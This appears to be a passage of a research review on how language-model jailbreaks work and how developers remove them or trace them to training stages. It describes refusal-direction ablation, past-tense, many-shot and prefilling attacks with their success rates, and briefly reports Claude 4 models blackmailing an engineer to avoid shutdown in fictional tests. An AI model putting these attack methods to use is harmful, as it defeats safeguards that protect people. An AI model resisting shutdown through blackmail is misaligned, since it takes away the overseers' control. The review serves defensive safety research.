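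Some details don't fit a simple explanation based on one shared mechanism. Several rotated directions worked well although they were only moderately similar to any of the receiving model's own directions, while some very similar ones worked less well. For one of the three base models, the alignment also relied on the fixed formatting tokens that surround every prompt. Chang and colleagues conclude that a refusal direction can be carried between runs, but they don't conclude that the receiving model uses that same direction.

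The findings of all three studies could be true. A base model may have no working refusal mechanism, while the way it organises information largely determines where post-training will put one. Chang and colleagues also mention Lu and colleagues (2026), in which versions of a model that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training. Researchers could give the same safety training to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. If the resulting refusal directions stayed the same from an early checkpoint onward, pretraining would have determined them long before the model learned to refuse.

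### Suppressing a capability without deleting it

Safety training may teach a model to refuse to give harmful information while leaving the information in its weights. In that case, a jailbreak only needs to stop the refusal, because the model already has the information.

The experiments that remove a refusal direction are good evidence for this. Removing a direction adds no knowledge of chemistry or programming, whereas fine-tuning a model on harmful answers could teach it new information. Anything useful in the edited model's answers must therefore come from what it had already learned. The edit also did little other damage in Chang and colleagues' models, where at most 0.5% of the responses to plain harmful requests were incoherent or impossible for the judge to label. Reblitz-Richardson used the same kind of edit to reduce OLMo 3 7B's refusal rate from 25% to zero, and the model's accuracy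 on moral judgements changed by only about two percentage points.

If the capability survives safety training, it can also survive later fine-tuning. Any change that weakens refusal could expose it again, even if the new training data are harmless. Fine-tuning could also make an old jailbreak more dangerous without weakening refusal. A general model might give a vague answer to a chemistry question asked with the jailbreak, while a variant fine-tuned on chemistry papers might give a detailed one.

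Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception to the idea that refusal is added to an otherwise unchanged model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the model's refusal direction, its accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions barely changed it. Refusal in this model shares some mechanisms with other abilities, so safety training may have changed more than whether the model answers or refuses.

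A broader objection is that these experiments counted refusals without measuring whether the answers were useful. Chang and colleagues' models also have only a billion parameters, so many may have contained little dangerous knowledge. A better test would use technical questions with answers that experts can check. Researchers could remove the refusal direction from a safety-trained model and compare its answers with those of its base model, prompted with examples so that it answers questions. If both answered equally well, safety training would have suppressed the capability without deleting it. If the safety-trained model did worse, training might have removed some of the knowledge, but researchers would first need to check that removing the refusal direction hadn't caused the loss.

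## Which changes remove a jailbreak, and which leave the weakness in place?

A developer can stop a jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it. If a model refuses the reported prompt but answers a reworded one, the developer has blocked only one way to get the harmful answer. Every model fine-tuned from the same weights may still have the weakness.

### A test of removal

A developer who claims to have removed a jailbreak should be able to show six things:

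| What the developer should show | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The original prompt no longer works | The fix did nothing |
| Reworded versions don't work either | The model learned to refuse one wording |
| A fresh search, with the same budget as before, finds no similar attack | An attacker only has to look again |
| The result holds with the system prompt and classifiers switched off | The protection is outside the weights, so copies of the model may lack it |
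| The result survives further fine-tuning on harmless data | Fine-tuned variants may lose the fix |
| Refusals of legitimate requests don't rise | The model may simply refuse more of everything |

A fix can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. For example, a company might reasonably rely on a classifier if it offers a model only through its own website, but not if it releases the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the classifier.

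Many published comparisons check only whether known attacks still work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that such attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. On three systems, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the attacks drew fewer unsafe responses than plain requests. But when Mitra searched for new attacks on a Gemma 4 model of the same size, the success rate rose from 4.6% for plain requests to 12.3%. The studies used different requests and judges, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but a good score against known attacks didn't rule out success with new ones.

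An attack can also fail because the model isn't capable enough to follow it. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that success generally fell on newer models. Some smaller models resisted better than larger ones, but only because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. Such a jailbreak could work again on a more capable variant, even if the safety training hadn't changed.

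The fresh search should use several methods, because a developer who tries only one could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), three attacks that add automatically generated strings to a request succeeded on 2% to 5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, even with the maximum number of queries. Another attack, labelled "Adaptive", succeeded on 44%. On Llama 2, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests, while one of the string attacks succeeded on 97%.

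### Adding the known attack to the training data

The most direct repair is to train the model to refuse the reported attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tried this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* on a simple jailbreak that rewords a harmful request as a question about how people did the thing in the past.

To measure how well the jailbreak worked, the researchers first had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests in the past tense up to 20 times. They counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones. A judge built on Llama 3 70B put the past-tense rate at 65%. With only one past-tense attempt per request, the rate was 57% according to GPT-4.

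The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests and counted how often it refused harmless requests on similar subjects. The conversation counts below are calculated from the proportions they report.

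| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The fix generalised to requests outside the training data, but every model that came close to stopping the attack also refused at least 22% of the harmless requests. The number of refusal examples was the same each time, so the differences between models came from the ordinary conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that more data could improve the trade-off. Where the attack succeeded on none of the 50 requests, its true success rate could still be about 6%.

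The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned anything beyond the past tense, because the same program, with the same instructions, reworded the requests for both training and testing. Future-tense versions had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, so rerunning them on the fine-tuned models would have been an easy further test. If they still worked as often, the training would have taught the model to refuse only one grammatical form.

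Replaying an old attack can make a model look almost completely fixed when a different attack still works. GCG strings developed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of the time on GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

### Does past-tense rewording still work?

The models in that study are now old, but later researchers have had success with the same idea. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that past-tense requests succeeded 84.4% of the time, the highest rate of any technique it tested, and that past-tense wording made models 1.41 times as likely to comply. If that ratio compares past-tense requests with direct ones, direct requests succeeded about 60% of the time, so many of the failures did not depend on tense.

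*PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the attack to models that produce images. The attack succeeded on 26% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 with a very small query budget. Changing only the verbs worked much less well than rewriting the whole request as a natural historical question. So the weakness may involve historical framing more than grammar, and a developer who trained a model only on past-tense verbs could miss it.

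Both studies came out before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI groups the stored jailbreaks in its Astra results by subject, so those results don't show whether past-tense wording still works.

### Training against attacks as they develop

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to refuse the attacks that succeed. This covers more than a fixed list of prompts, because the attacks change as the model improves. But the model learns mainly from the kinds of attack the developer chose to run.

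The open model R2D2 had this kind of training against GCG strings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense requests succeeded on it 98% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, or 56% with the Llama judge. R2D2 was already weak, since 23% of direct requests succeeded by the GPT-4 judge's count. Even so, the result suggests that training a model to resist strings of odd text does little to protect it against fluent questions.

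Developers can also attack a model's internal activations instead of its input text. They nudge the activations towards a harmful answer and train the model to refuse anyway. They hope that one nudge will stand in for many prompts that would have the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that a targeted form of this training made models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. A developer would still need to search for text attacks afterwards to show that the training had removed a particular jailbreak, because users of a closed product can't change its activations.

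### Making an attack longer but not impossible

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

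They measured the probability *P* that a model would give a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. On average, it followed a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

A lower −log P means a more likely answer. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly extra examples make it more likely, and *K* is a floor that extra examples cannot push −log P below.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and *K* is 0, and that safety training raises *C* from 4 to 16. The probabilities change as follows:

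| Examples in the prompt | −log P before | Probability before | −log P after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1 | 36.8% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88.2% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

A tester who uses one example would think the training had completely succeeded, and the model still does well with 16. But an attacker can reach any earlier probability by using 16 times as many examples, and quadrupling the number of examples still halves −log P. If the training had instead left *C* at 4 and cut α to 0.1, the attacker would need about a million examples to reach 36.8%.

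Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* without reducing α. They then trained models on harmless responses to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, using supervised fine-tuning in one experiment and reinforcement learning in another. Again, *C* rose and α hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning gave no lasting protection even in tests with only 30 examples, three times the longest attack in training.

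This might be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but limiting prompt length makes a model less useful. An attacker can also combine many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak that lowers *C* again. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples.

### A more successful repair on a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, some of which showed the assistant refusing after a long run of harmful answers. Half of the attacks used the model's normal markers for user and assistant turns, and the other half used invented markers, because a company that hosts a model can strip out the real ones.

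Against the longest attacks, the share of appropriate answers on one set of harmful questions rose from 56% to 98%, according to a Claude judge. On a test of whether the model could be made to insult its user, the share rose from 4% to 100%. After the training, extra examples also helped the attacker much less, and on some tests not at all. Anil and colleagues had not achieved this.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the invented markers made the difference, since the training didn't generalise without them. The length of the attacks may also have mattered. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on attacks with up to 49 harmful exchanges, or 65 for insults, and tested it with no more than 48. Anil and colleagues tested on longer attacks than they had trained on, which is harder. After Ackerman and Panickssery's repair, adding examples still made the attack somewhat more effective on one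 set of harmful questions. They estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, which would take four times as much text as the model accepts.

The repair had few obvious side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it could still learn a harmless pattern from examples. But judges who compared the two models' answers in ordinary conversations side by side preferred the original's. The Claude judge chose the original in 53% of cases and the repaired model in 22%. The researchers attribute this preference to a change in style, and neither model gave any truly inappropriate answers.

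They also tried to help the model recognise who had written each part of the prompt by adding signals to its activations. At every strength, the signals either had too little effect or also disrupted ordinary learning from examples. This is a difficulty for any repair of many-shot jailbreaking, because a model may use the same mechanism to learn harmful and harmless patterns.

### Warnings and later attacks that use examples

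Some defences change the prompt without changing the model. When Anil and colleagues placed warnings before and after an attack containing 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals before the attack lowered the rate only to 54%. They left it to later work to test whether the warnings also made the model less helpful.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a similar defence, which places one example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. According to the paper, harmful examples gradually move the model's representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal, and the safe example helps counteract this. This may be why the position of the refusals matters, since refusals at the start of the prompt come before the harmful examples have had any effect.

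None of this removes the weakness from the weights, so a company that copied the model without the warning would have the original problem.

*We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, reports that an attack using only 10 examples had a 60% success rate on GPT-5.4 with the best settings, but 0% on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The company concludes that later updates introduced the vulnerability. However, if it chose the settings because they worked on GPT-5.4, different settings might have worked on GPT-5. Searching for the best settings separately on each model, with the same budget, would test this.

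### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

A developer can train a model to consider its safety rules before it answers, instead of teaching it to refuse particular prompts. This might generalise better, because the same rule applies however the user words the request. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way in 2024.

Past-tense requests still worked on o1-preview 78% of the time and on o1-mini 84% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. In summaries of their reasoning, the o1 models often noted that a request might be harmful, but they misapplied the rule against helping with such requests and answered because the question was about history.

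The answers were often less useful than those from earlier models because they gave general information instead of the detailed recipe the attacker wanted. The Llama judge put the success rate at 50% for both o1 models. Reasoning may therefore have reduced the harm more than the refusal figures show.

Written reasoning also gives attackers something new to manipulate. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReSI* that H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's safety reasoning, succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests to four recent models before they had any further safety training. They then tried to repair the models with a different approach.

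### Searching for a better training recipe

Each round of ReSI ("recursive safety improvement") starts with three attack programs searching for jailbreaks that work on the current model. An automated system then runs short training trials, with GPT-4o proposing the changes. The trials combine successful attacks with several training methods, including one that teaches the model to criticise its own answers. The system runs the most promising combinations, usually two, as full training runs and adjusts them if they cause problems.

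If the model starts refusing harmless requests, the system adds new harmless requests that have the same form as the attacks. In the past-tense case, it would add ordinary historical questions so that the model couldn't learn to refuse everything about the past.

A new version becomes the starting point for the next round only if it passes three checks:

- attacks succeed less often than on the current version;
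- it fully answers harmless requests nearly as often as the original model, with a drop of no more than three percentage points;
- it follows instructions nearly as well as the original model, with the same limit.

The comparison with the original model matters because small losses could add up to a large one if each round were allowed to lose another three points compared with the round before.

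Zheng and colleagues ran ReSI on four models. The table gives their results before and after, with attack success in the first three rows.

| | Qwen3.6 27B | Ministral 3 14B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Safin-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (similar to the training attacks) | 11.1% → 0.5% | 85.2% → 2.6% | 35.2% → 0.7% | 2.1% → 0.4% |
| H-CoT (hijacks reasoning) | 72% → 4% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 0% | 82% → 6% |
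| X-Teaming (adapts over several turns) | 80.5% → 17.0% | 100% → 27.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 64.8% → 43.4% |
| Harmless requests fully answered | 96.0% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the best evidence that the repair reached beyond known attacks. Training did not include X-Teaming, which adapts its attacks to each model's answers. The researchers gave it the same limits before and after the repair, so the test comes close to a fresh search with equal resources. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which means nearly a third of the attacks still worked.

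The H-CoT results are less independent because the researchers chose between versions of some models using H-CoT requests that overlapped with the final test. The same is true of the harmless requests. GPT-4o judged the attacks both during training and in the final test, so the models may partly have learned what GPT-4o accepts. Only answers with its highest harm score counted as successful attacks, so an answer scored one point lower could contain clearly prohibited material and still count as a failure.

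The repair also lowered Ministral's score on a test of difficult science questions, from 71.2% to 66.2%. Each comparison comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

A simpler method sometimes did equally well. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen to the same 17.0%, although the resulting model fully answered only 92.0% of the harmless requests. On DeepSeek, MAGIC barely helped, and X-Teaming still succeeded 97.5% of the time. A training recipe that works on one model family may therefore fail on another, which is a good reason to search for a recipe for each family.

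For all four models, ReSI stopped when no new version passed the checks, but further improvement may still have been possible. The system measured safety gains on small sets of WildJailbreak or H-CoT requests, and once nearly all of those attacks fail, a safer model can score only slightly higher. Adding X-Teaming to the checks might have let the process continue, but the researchers would then have needed another unseen attack for the final test.

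The final tests don't include further fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken a model's safety training. To test its effect, researchers could fine-tune the repaired and original models on the same customer-service chats, then run X-Teaming on both again. If the repaired model lost most of its advantage, companies that customise it would need to repeat the repair.

### What classifiers can and can't fix

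Developers can often add a classifier quickly, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but the classifier can fail on the same kinds of prompts as the model. The input filters around OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of direct harmful requests on average, but only 27% of harmful requests phrased in the past tense.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that most of the 28 jailbreaks studied do not defeat current classifiers. However, Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets past deployed safeguards, and the model's answers remain about as good as usual.

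The study mainly measures how much a jailbreak lowers answer quality. Across five Claude models and five biology tests, more capable models lost less quality. Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost almost none under nearly all the attacks, although losses tended to be larger on harder reasoning tasks. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbroken model giving poor answers if a classifier misses the attack.

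*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also found none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, much of this protection probably comes from outside the weights, since the model alone resisted only 5.8% of OpenAI's stored high-risk biology jailbreaks. But the two tests differ in several ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

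Individual attacks can still succeed on a model that has no universal jailbreak, and an attacker with only one question needs only one of them. X-Teaming, which develops a separate attack for each request, succeeded on 56.7% to 84.9% of requests to the four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Protection can also weaken between releases with similar names. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a persuasion attack with no search or feedback succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, the attack did almost as well as a method that searches through many versions of a prompt. Developers should therefore repeat the whole test after an update, even if the safeguards are the same.

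### Changing who can write the start of an answer

Interface changes can make an attack impossible for ordinary users. Some programming interfaces let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. This is useful when answers must start in a set format, but it also allows prefilling attacks. In tests by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), summarised by Kien Do of TrendAI Research, pre-written openings succeeded up to 77.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and about 95% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Small changes to the opening greatly affected the success rate, so a filter for a few known openings would probably miss others.

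If the developer removes the option to prefill an answer, customers can still ask the model to begin in a certain way. The model may do so, but it can also refuse. The weights stay the same, so anyone who runs an open copy can still use the original attack.

A developer could instead train the model to keep refusing beyond the first words, for example by showing it answers that start harmfully and then stop. In the earlier hypothetical example, this training reduced the success rate of prefilling from 60.5% to 7.7%, but an attacker with 30 tries would still have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. For a closed product, the developer could use both methods. Removing the prefill option blocks prefilling, and the training makes the model more likely to recover from attacks that get it to start an answer some other way.

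Interface changes help less against many-shot jailbreaking. When Anil and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert invented assistant turns, so the basic attack required API access. But an attacker could also write the whole dialogue as ordinary text with different labels. In tests on Claude 2.0, changing the labels did not reduce the benefit of adding examples, and it seemed to make the attack more effective.

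When a model's weights are open, the developer no longer controls the interface, so it can't rely on classifiers or interface limits. Davies says his team has seen much less progress on models whose weights attackers can change, because the attackers can remove any guardrails. Even if a repair passes every other test, an attacker may be able to remove it with further training.

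## How is a recurring failure traced to a training stage or a reward?

A developer can often block a jailbreak without knowing what caused it. The next model may then fail in the same way, because the developer trains it with the same data or rewards. Finding the cause requires the saved checkpoints, the training data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training, which outsiders rarely have.

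To find where a jailbreak arose, the developer runs the same test on the saved checkpoints and looks for the point where the jailbreak's success rate changes. The developer then repeats the training from the checkpoint just before that point, with one part of the training removed or swapped. If the jailbreak no longer works after this run but still works after an unchanged repeat, that part contributed to it.

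### Testing every checkpoint

As in a replay test, only the model should change from one test to the next. Suppose the hypothetical company with the role-play jailbreak makes 200 independent attempts on each of six checkpoints of version B:

| Checkpoint | Role-play attacks that work |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9% |
| After preference training | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,000 | 11% |
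| Reinforcement learning, step 2,000 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 3,000 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 4,000 | 33% |

With 200 attempts, chance can easily move a rate near 10% by four points in either direction, so it may explain the differences between 8% and 12%. The jump to 31% is far too large to be chance, so the company should look first at what the model trained on between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

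With many checkpoints, the company can save time by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and so on. If the first of 65 checkpoints is safe and the last is weak, six more tests are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints between which the rate rises. But this shortcut finds only one rise if the rate rises, falls and rises again, and it misses a weakness that appears and disappears before training ends.

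Checkpoints from different stages can be hard to compare. The test is meaningful only from supervised fine-tuning onward, when the model begins to learn refusals. An early checkpoint may also resist the role-play because it can't yet keep up a character, so the company should run harmless role-plays alongside the harmful ones. If the model became much better at both between steps 2,000 and 3,000, it may have learned to keep up a character without becoming less inclined to refuse.

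A fixed test can also stop measuring the same thing if the model learns to recognise tests. OpenAI followed its o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about graders and oversight in general. This increase appeared even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The results show that the habit grew during this stage of training, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without particular tasks, which would have helped to identify the cause.

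### Retraining from the checkpoint before the change

In the example, the company would make several copies of the step 2,000 checkpoint and train each for another 1,000 steps. One copy should repeat the original training unchanged. If the jailbreak does not return in that copy, the original rise may have been partly chance, and a low rate in the other copies would be weak evidence about the cause.

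Another copy could train without the reward for staying in character, a removal that researchers call an ablation. A further copy could keep the reward but replace the new creative-writing dialogues with old ones. Replacing data often isolates its effect better than removing it, because removal also shortens the training or makes the model see the remaining examples more often. Removing a reward has a similar side effect, because it gives the remaining rewards more influence.

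*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using ablations to build a table that links symptoms to causes. Its examples concern rewards for an AI agent that searches for information. If the agent's reward keeps climbing while its accuracy falls, the part of the reward that checks correctness is probably missing or too weak. The paper rates the evidence for each entry, and only this entry's evidence is rated strong. Another entry is based on a run that ran out of memory at step 618, and a third on a run that the researchers had paused.

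Repeating the same training doesn't give exactly the same result. Across a set of 150 small models that Chang and colleagues tested, the order of the post-training examples accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often models failed. The company should therefore train each kind of copy several times with different seeds. If the test compares only how the runs rank, three runs of each kind are too few for a significant result, as with Mitra's three searches per model. With four of each, the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Running more attacks on a single copy measures that copy more precisely but doesn't show how much another copy would differ.

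### When two changes work together

Suppose that the company changed both its fine-tuning data and its reward before the jailbreak became more common. To separate the two, it trains a model with each combination and measures how often the jailbreak works:

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 8% | 24% |
| New data | 10% | 41% |

The new data alone raise the rate by 2 points, and the new reward alone raises it by 16. If these effects simply added up, the model with both changes would have a rate of 26% (8 + 2 + 16). The actual rate is 41%, so the other 15 points come from an interaction between the two changes:

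interaction = 41 − 24 − 10 + 8 = 15.

If the new data contain long fictional dialogues and the new reward favours staying in character, the dialogues may make the model respond in character more often during reinforcement learning, and the reward can reinforce each of these responses.

The new data raise the rate by 2 points with the old reward and by 17 with the new one, so the company can't say how much of the rise was due to the data without also saying which reward it used. A team that tested the data only with the old reward would probably have approved them. If a team instead started from the finished model and restored one old ingredient at a time, restoring the old data would lower the rate by 17 points and restoring the old reward would lower it by 31. Those reductions total 48 points, although the whole rise was only 33. A table that gives each symptom a single cause, like the one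 in *What Broke & Why*, would not show that part of the rise required both changes.

Restoring the old reward is the better single repair for the company's immediate purposes. It lowers the rate to 10%, compared with 24% for restoring the old data.

The size of an interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Combining the two separate effects using odds instead of percentages gives an expected rate of about 29%. This is still well below 41%, so the conclusion holds on both scales, although it might not for a smaller interaction.

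An interaction is also harder to measure than a single effect, because it combines the errors from all four models. If repeated training runs of the same kind typically differ from their average by 4 points, an estimate of the interaction from one run of each kind will typically be off by 8, and an apparent interaction of 15 points could be chance. Four runs of each kind would halve that error but require 16 training runs. The number of combinations doubles with every further suspect, so ten suspects would give 1,024 combinations. A developer therefore needs to shorten the list with the checkpoint tests before retraining.

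### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The best-documented public attempt to trace a behaviour across several model versions concerns a verbal habit, not a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, a second investigation found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest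 of ChatGPT.

Mentions of creatures such as goblins had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, though the system prompt was another possible cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

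Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks had more to do with goblins. But an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised its reward. OpenAI could check this without retraining by replacing the creature words in those outputs with plainer ones and scoring them again.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

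It also describes how the habit can grow from one version to the next. Reinforcement learning rewards some playful outputs that contain the words, so the model uses them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words more common still. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

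### What OpenAI observed and what it changed

Most of this evidence is observational. OpenAI counted words, compared scores and searched data, but it doesn't report a training run that left out only the Nerdy reward. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that a single reward mechanism was responsible for the Nerdy personality's preference for creature language. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

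OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This supports the view that the personality was producing many of the mentions in ChatGPT. The drop can't show where the habit came from, because switching off a personality option doesn't change the model's weights.

OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy system prompt can't be the only cause. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the problem, so the habit could have reached it through the reward, the reused outputs or both.

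A two-by-two experiment could separate the effects of the reward and the reused outputs. OpenAI would train one model with both, one with only the reward, one with only the reused outputs and one with neither. If the model with only the reused outputs still mentioned goblins often, removing the reward would not be enough to prevent the habit in the next version.

OpenAI's repair doesn't settle the question, because it both removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. If later models stopped mentioning goblins, we would know that the combination worked, but not which part was necessary. Whether they did stop is also unconfirmed, since OpenAI does not appear to have published counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 to compare with those for earlier models.

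It was too late to change the training data for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction discouraging the creature words to the developer prompt in Codex, which left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone with access can compare GPT-5.5 with and without it. Developers rarely make this kind of comparison possible for a jailbreak.

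The goblin case makes it more plausible that a reward for one product setting could increase jailbreaks elsewhere. For example, a company might reward a storytelling personality for staying in character, then find that its ordinary assistant also stays in character when it should refuse. This would be harder to trace than the goblins were, because a program can count a word in everyday conversations, but a jailbreak may not appear in them until somebody tries it. Safety training also discourages jailbreaks, so it could hide the effect of a bad reward until that training changed.

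### The missing dataset in Claude 4

Anthropic found a failure much closer to a jailbreak while training Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Early snapshots would comply with many plainly harmful requests if the system prompt told them to. In one test, the system prompt presented the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and the model tried to find illegal goods for the user. When the system prompt asked for help deceiving an app's own users, early snapshots complied in almost every typical test.

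Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the only cause, even though the missing examples closely match the failure, and it had to change its alignment fine-tuning in several ways to fix the problem. The final model's compliance rate in the app tests fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

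Anthropic doesn't give results for a version with only the dataset restored. That version would show how much of the failure the omission explained. If the rate fell only halfway, the developer would know to look for another cause, perhaps something new in the training that made the model more willing to follow system prompts in general.

Anthropic traced another problem in an early checkpoint to pretraining. The model sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional company from a scenario Anthropic had used in an experiment on deceptive behaviour. About 150,000 public transcripts from that experiment were in the pretraining data, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. The behaviour appeared most often when a prompt used the same unusual formatting tags as the transcripts or asked about animal welfare, a topic in the scenario.

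There is strong evidence that the transcripts caused the failure, although Anthropic doesn't report a second pretraining run without them. Few other sources could have taught the model the name of an invented company and the tags that went with it. A role-play jailbreak usually can't be traced through such distinctive details, because stories and dialogues appear throughout a model's training data. Anthropic mostly but not completely removed the problem by training the model to answer the experiment's prompts as Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have done.

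On one test of many-shot jailbreaking, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 3 Opus. When a rate hardly changes between releases, comparing the releases doesn't help a developer find the cause. The developer would have to test checkpoints from one model's training, or change a part of training that all the models share and see whether the rate changes.

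### Choosing between explanations at Anthropic

Claude 4 models also took unethical actions on their own in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This isn't a jailbreak, because nobody asks the model for harmful help, but Anthropic's investigation went further than the public account of the missing dataset. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

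- the safety training itself had accidentally encouraged the behaviour;
- training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect;
- the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In one experiment, they trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same fine-tuning as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved less. With a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

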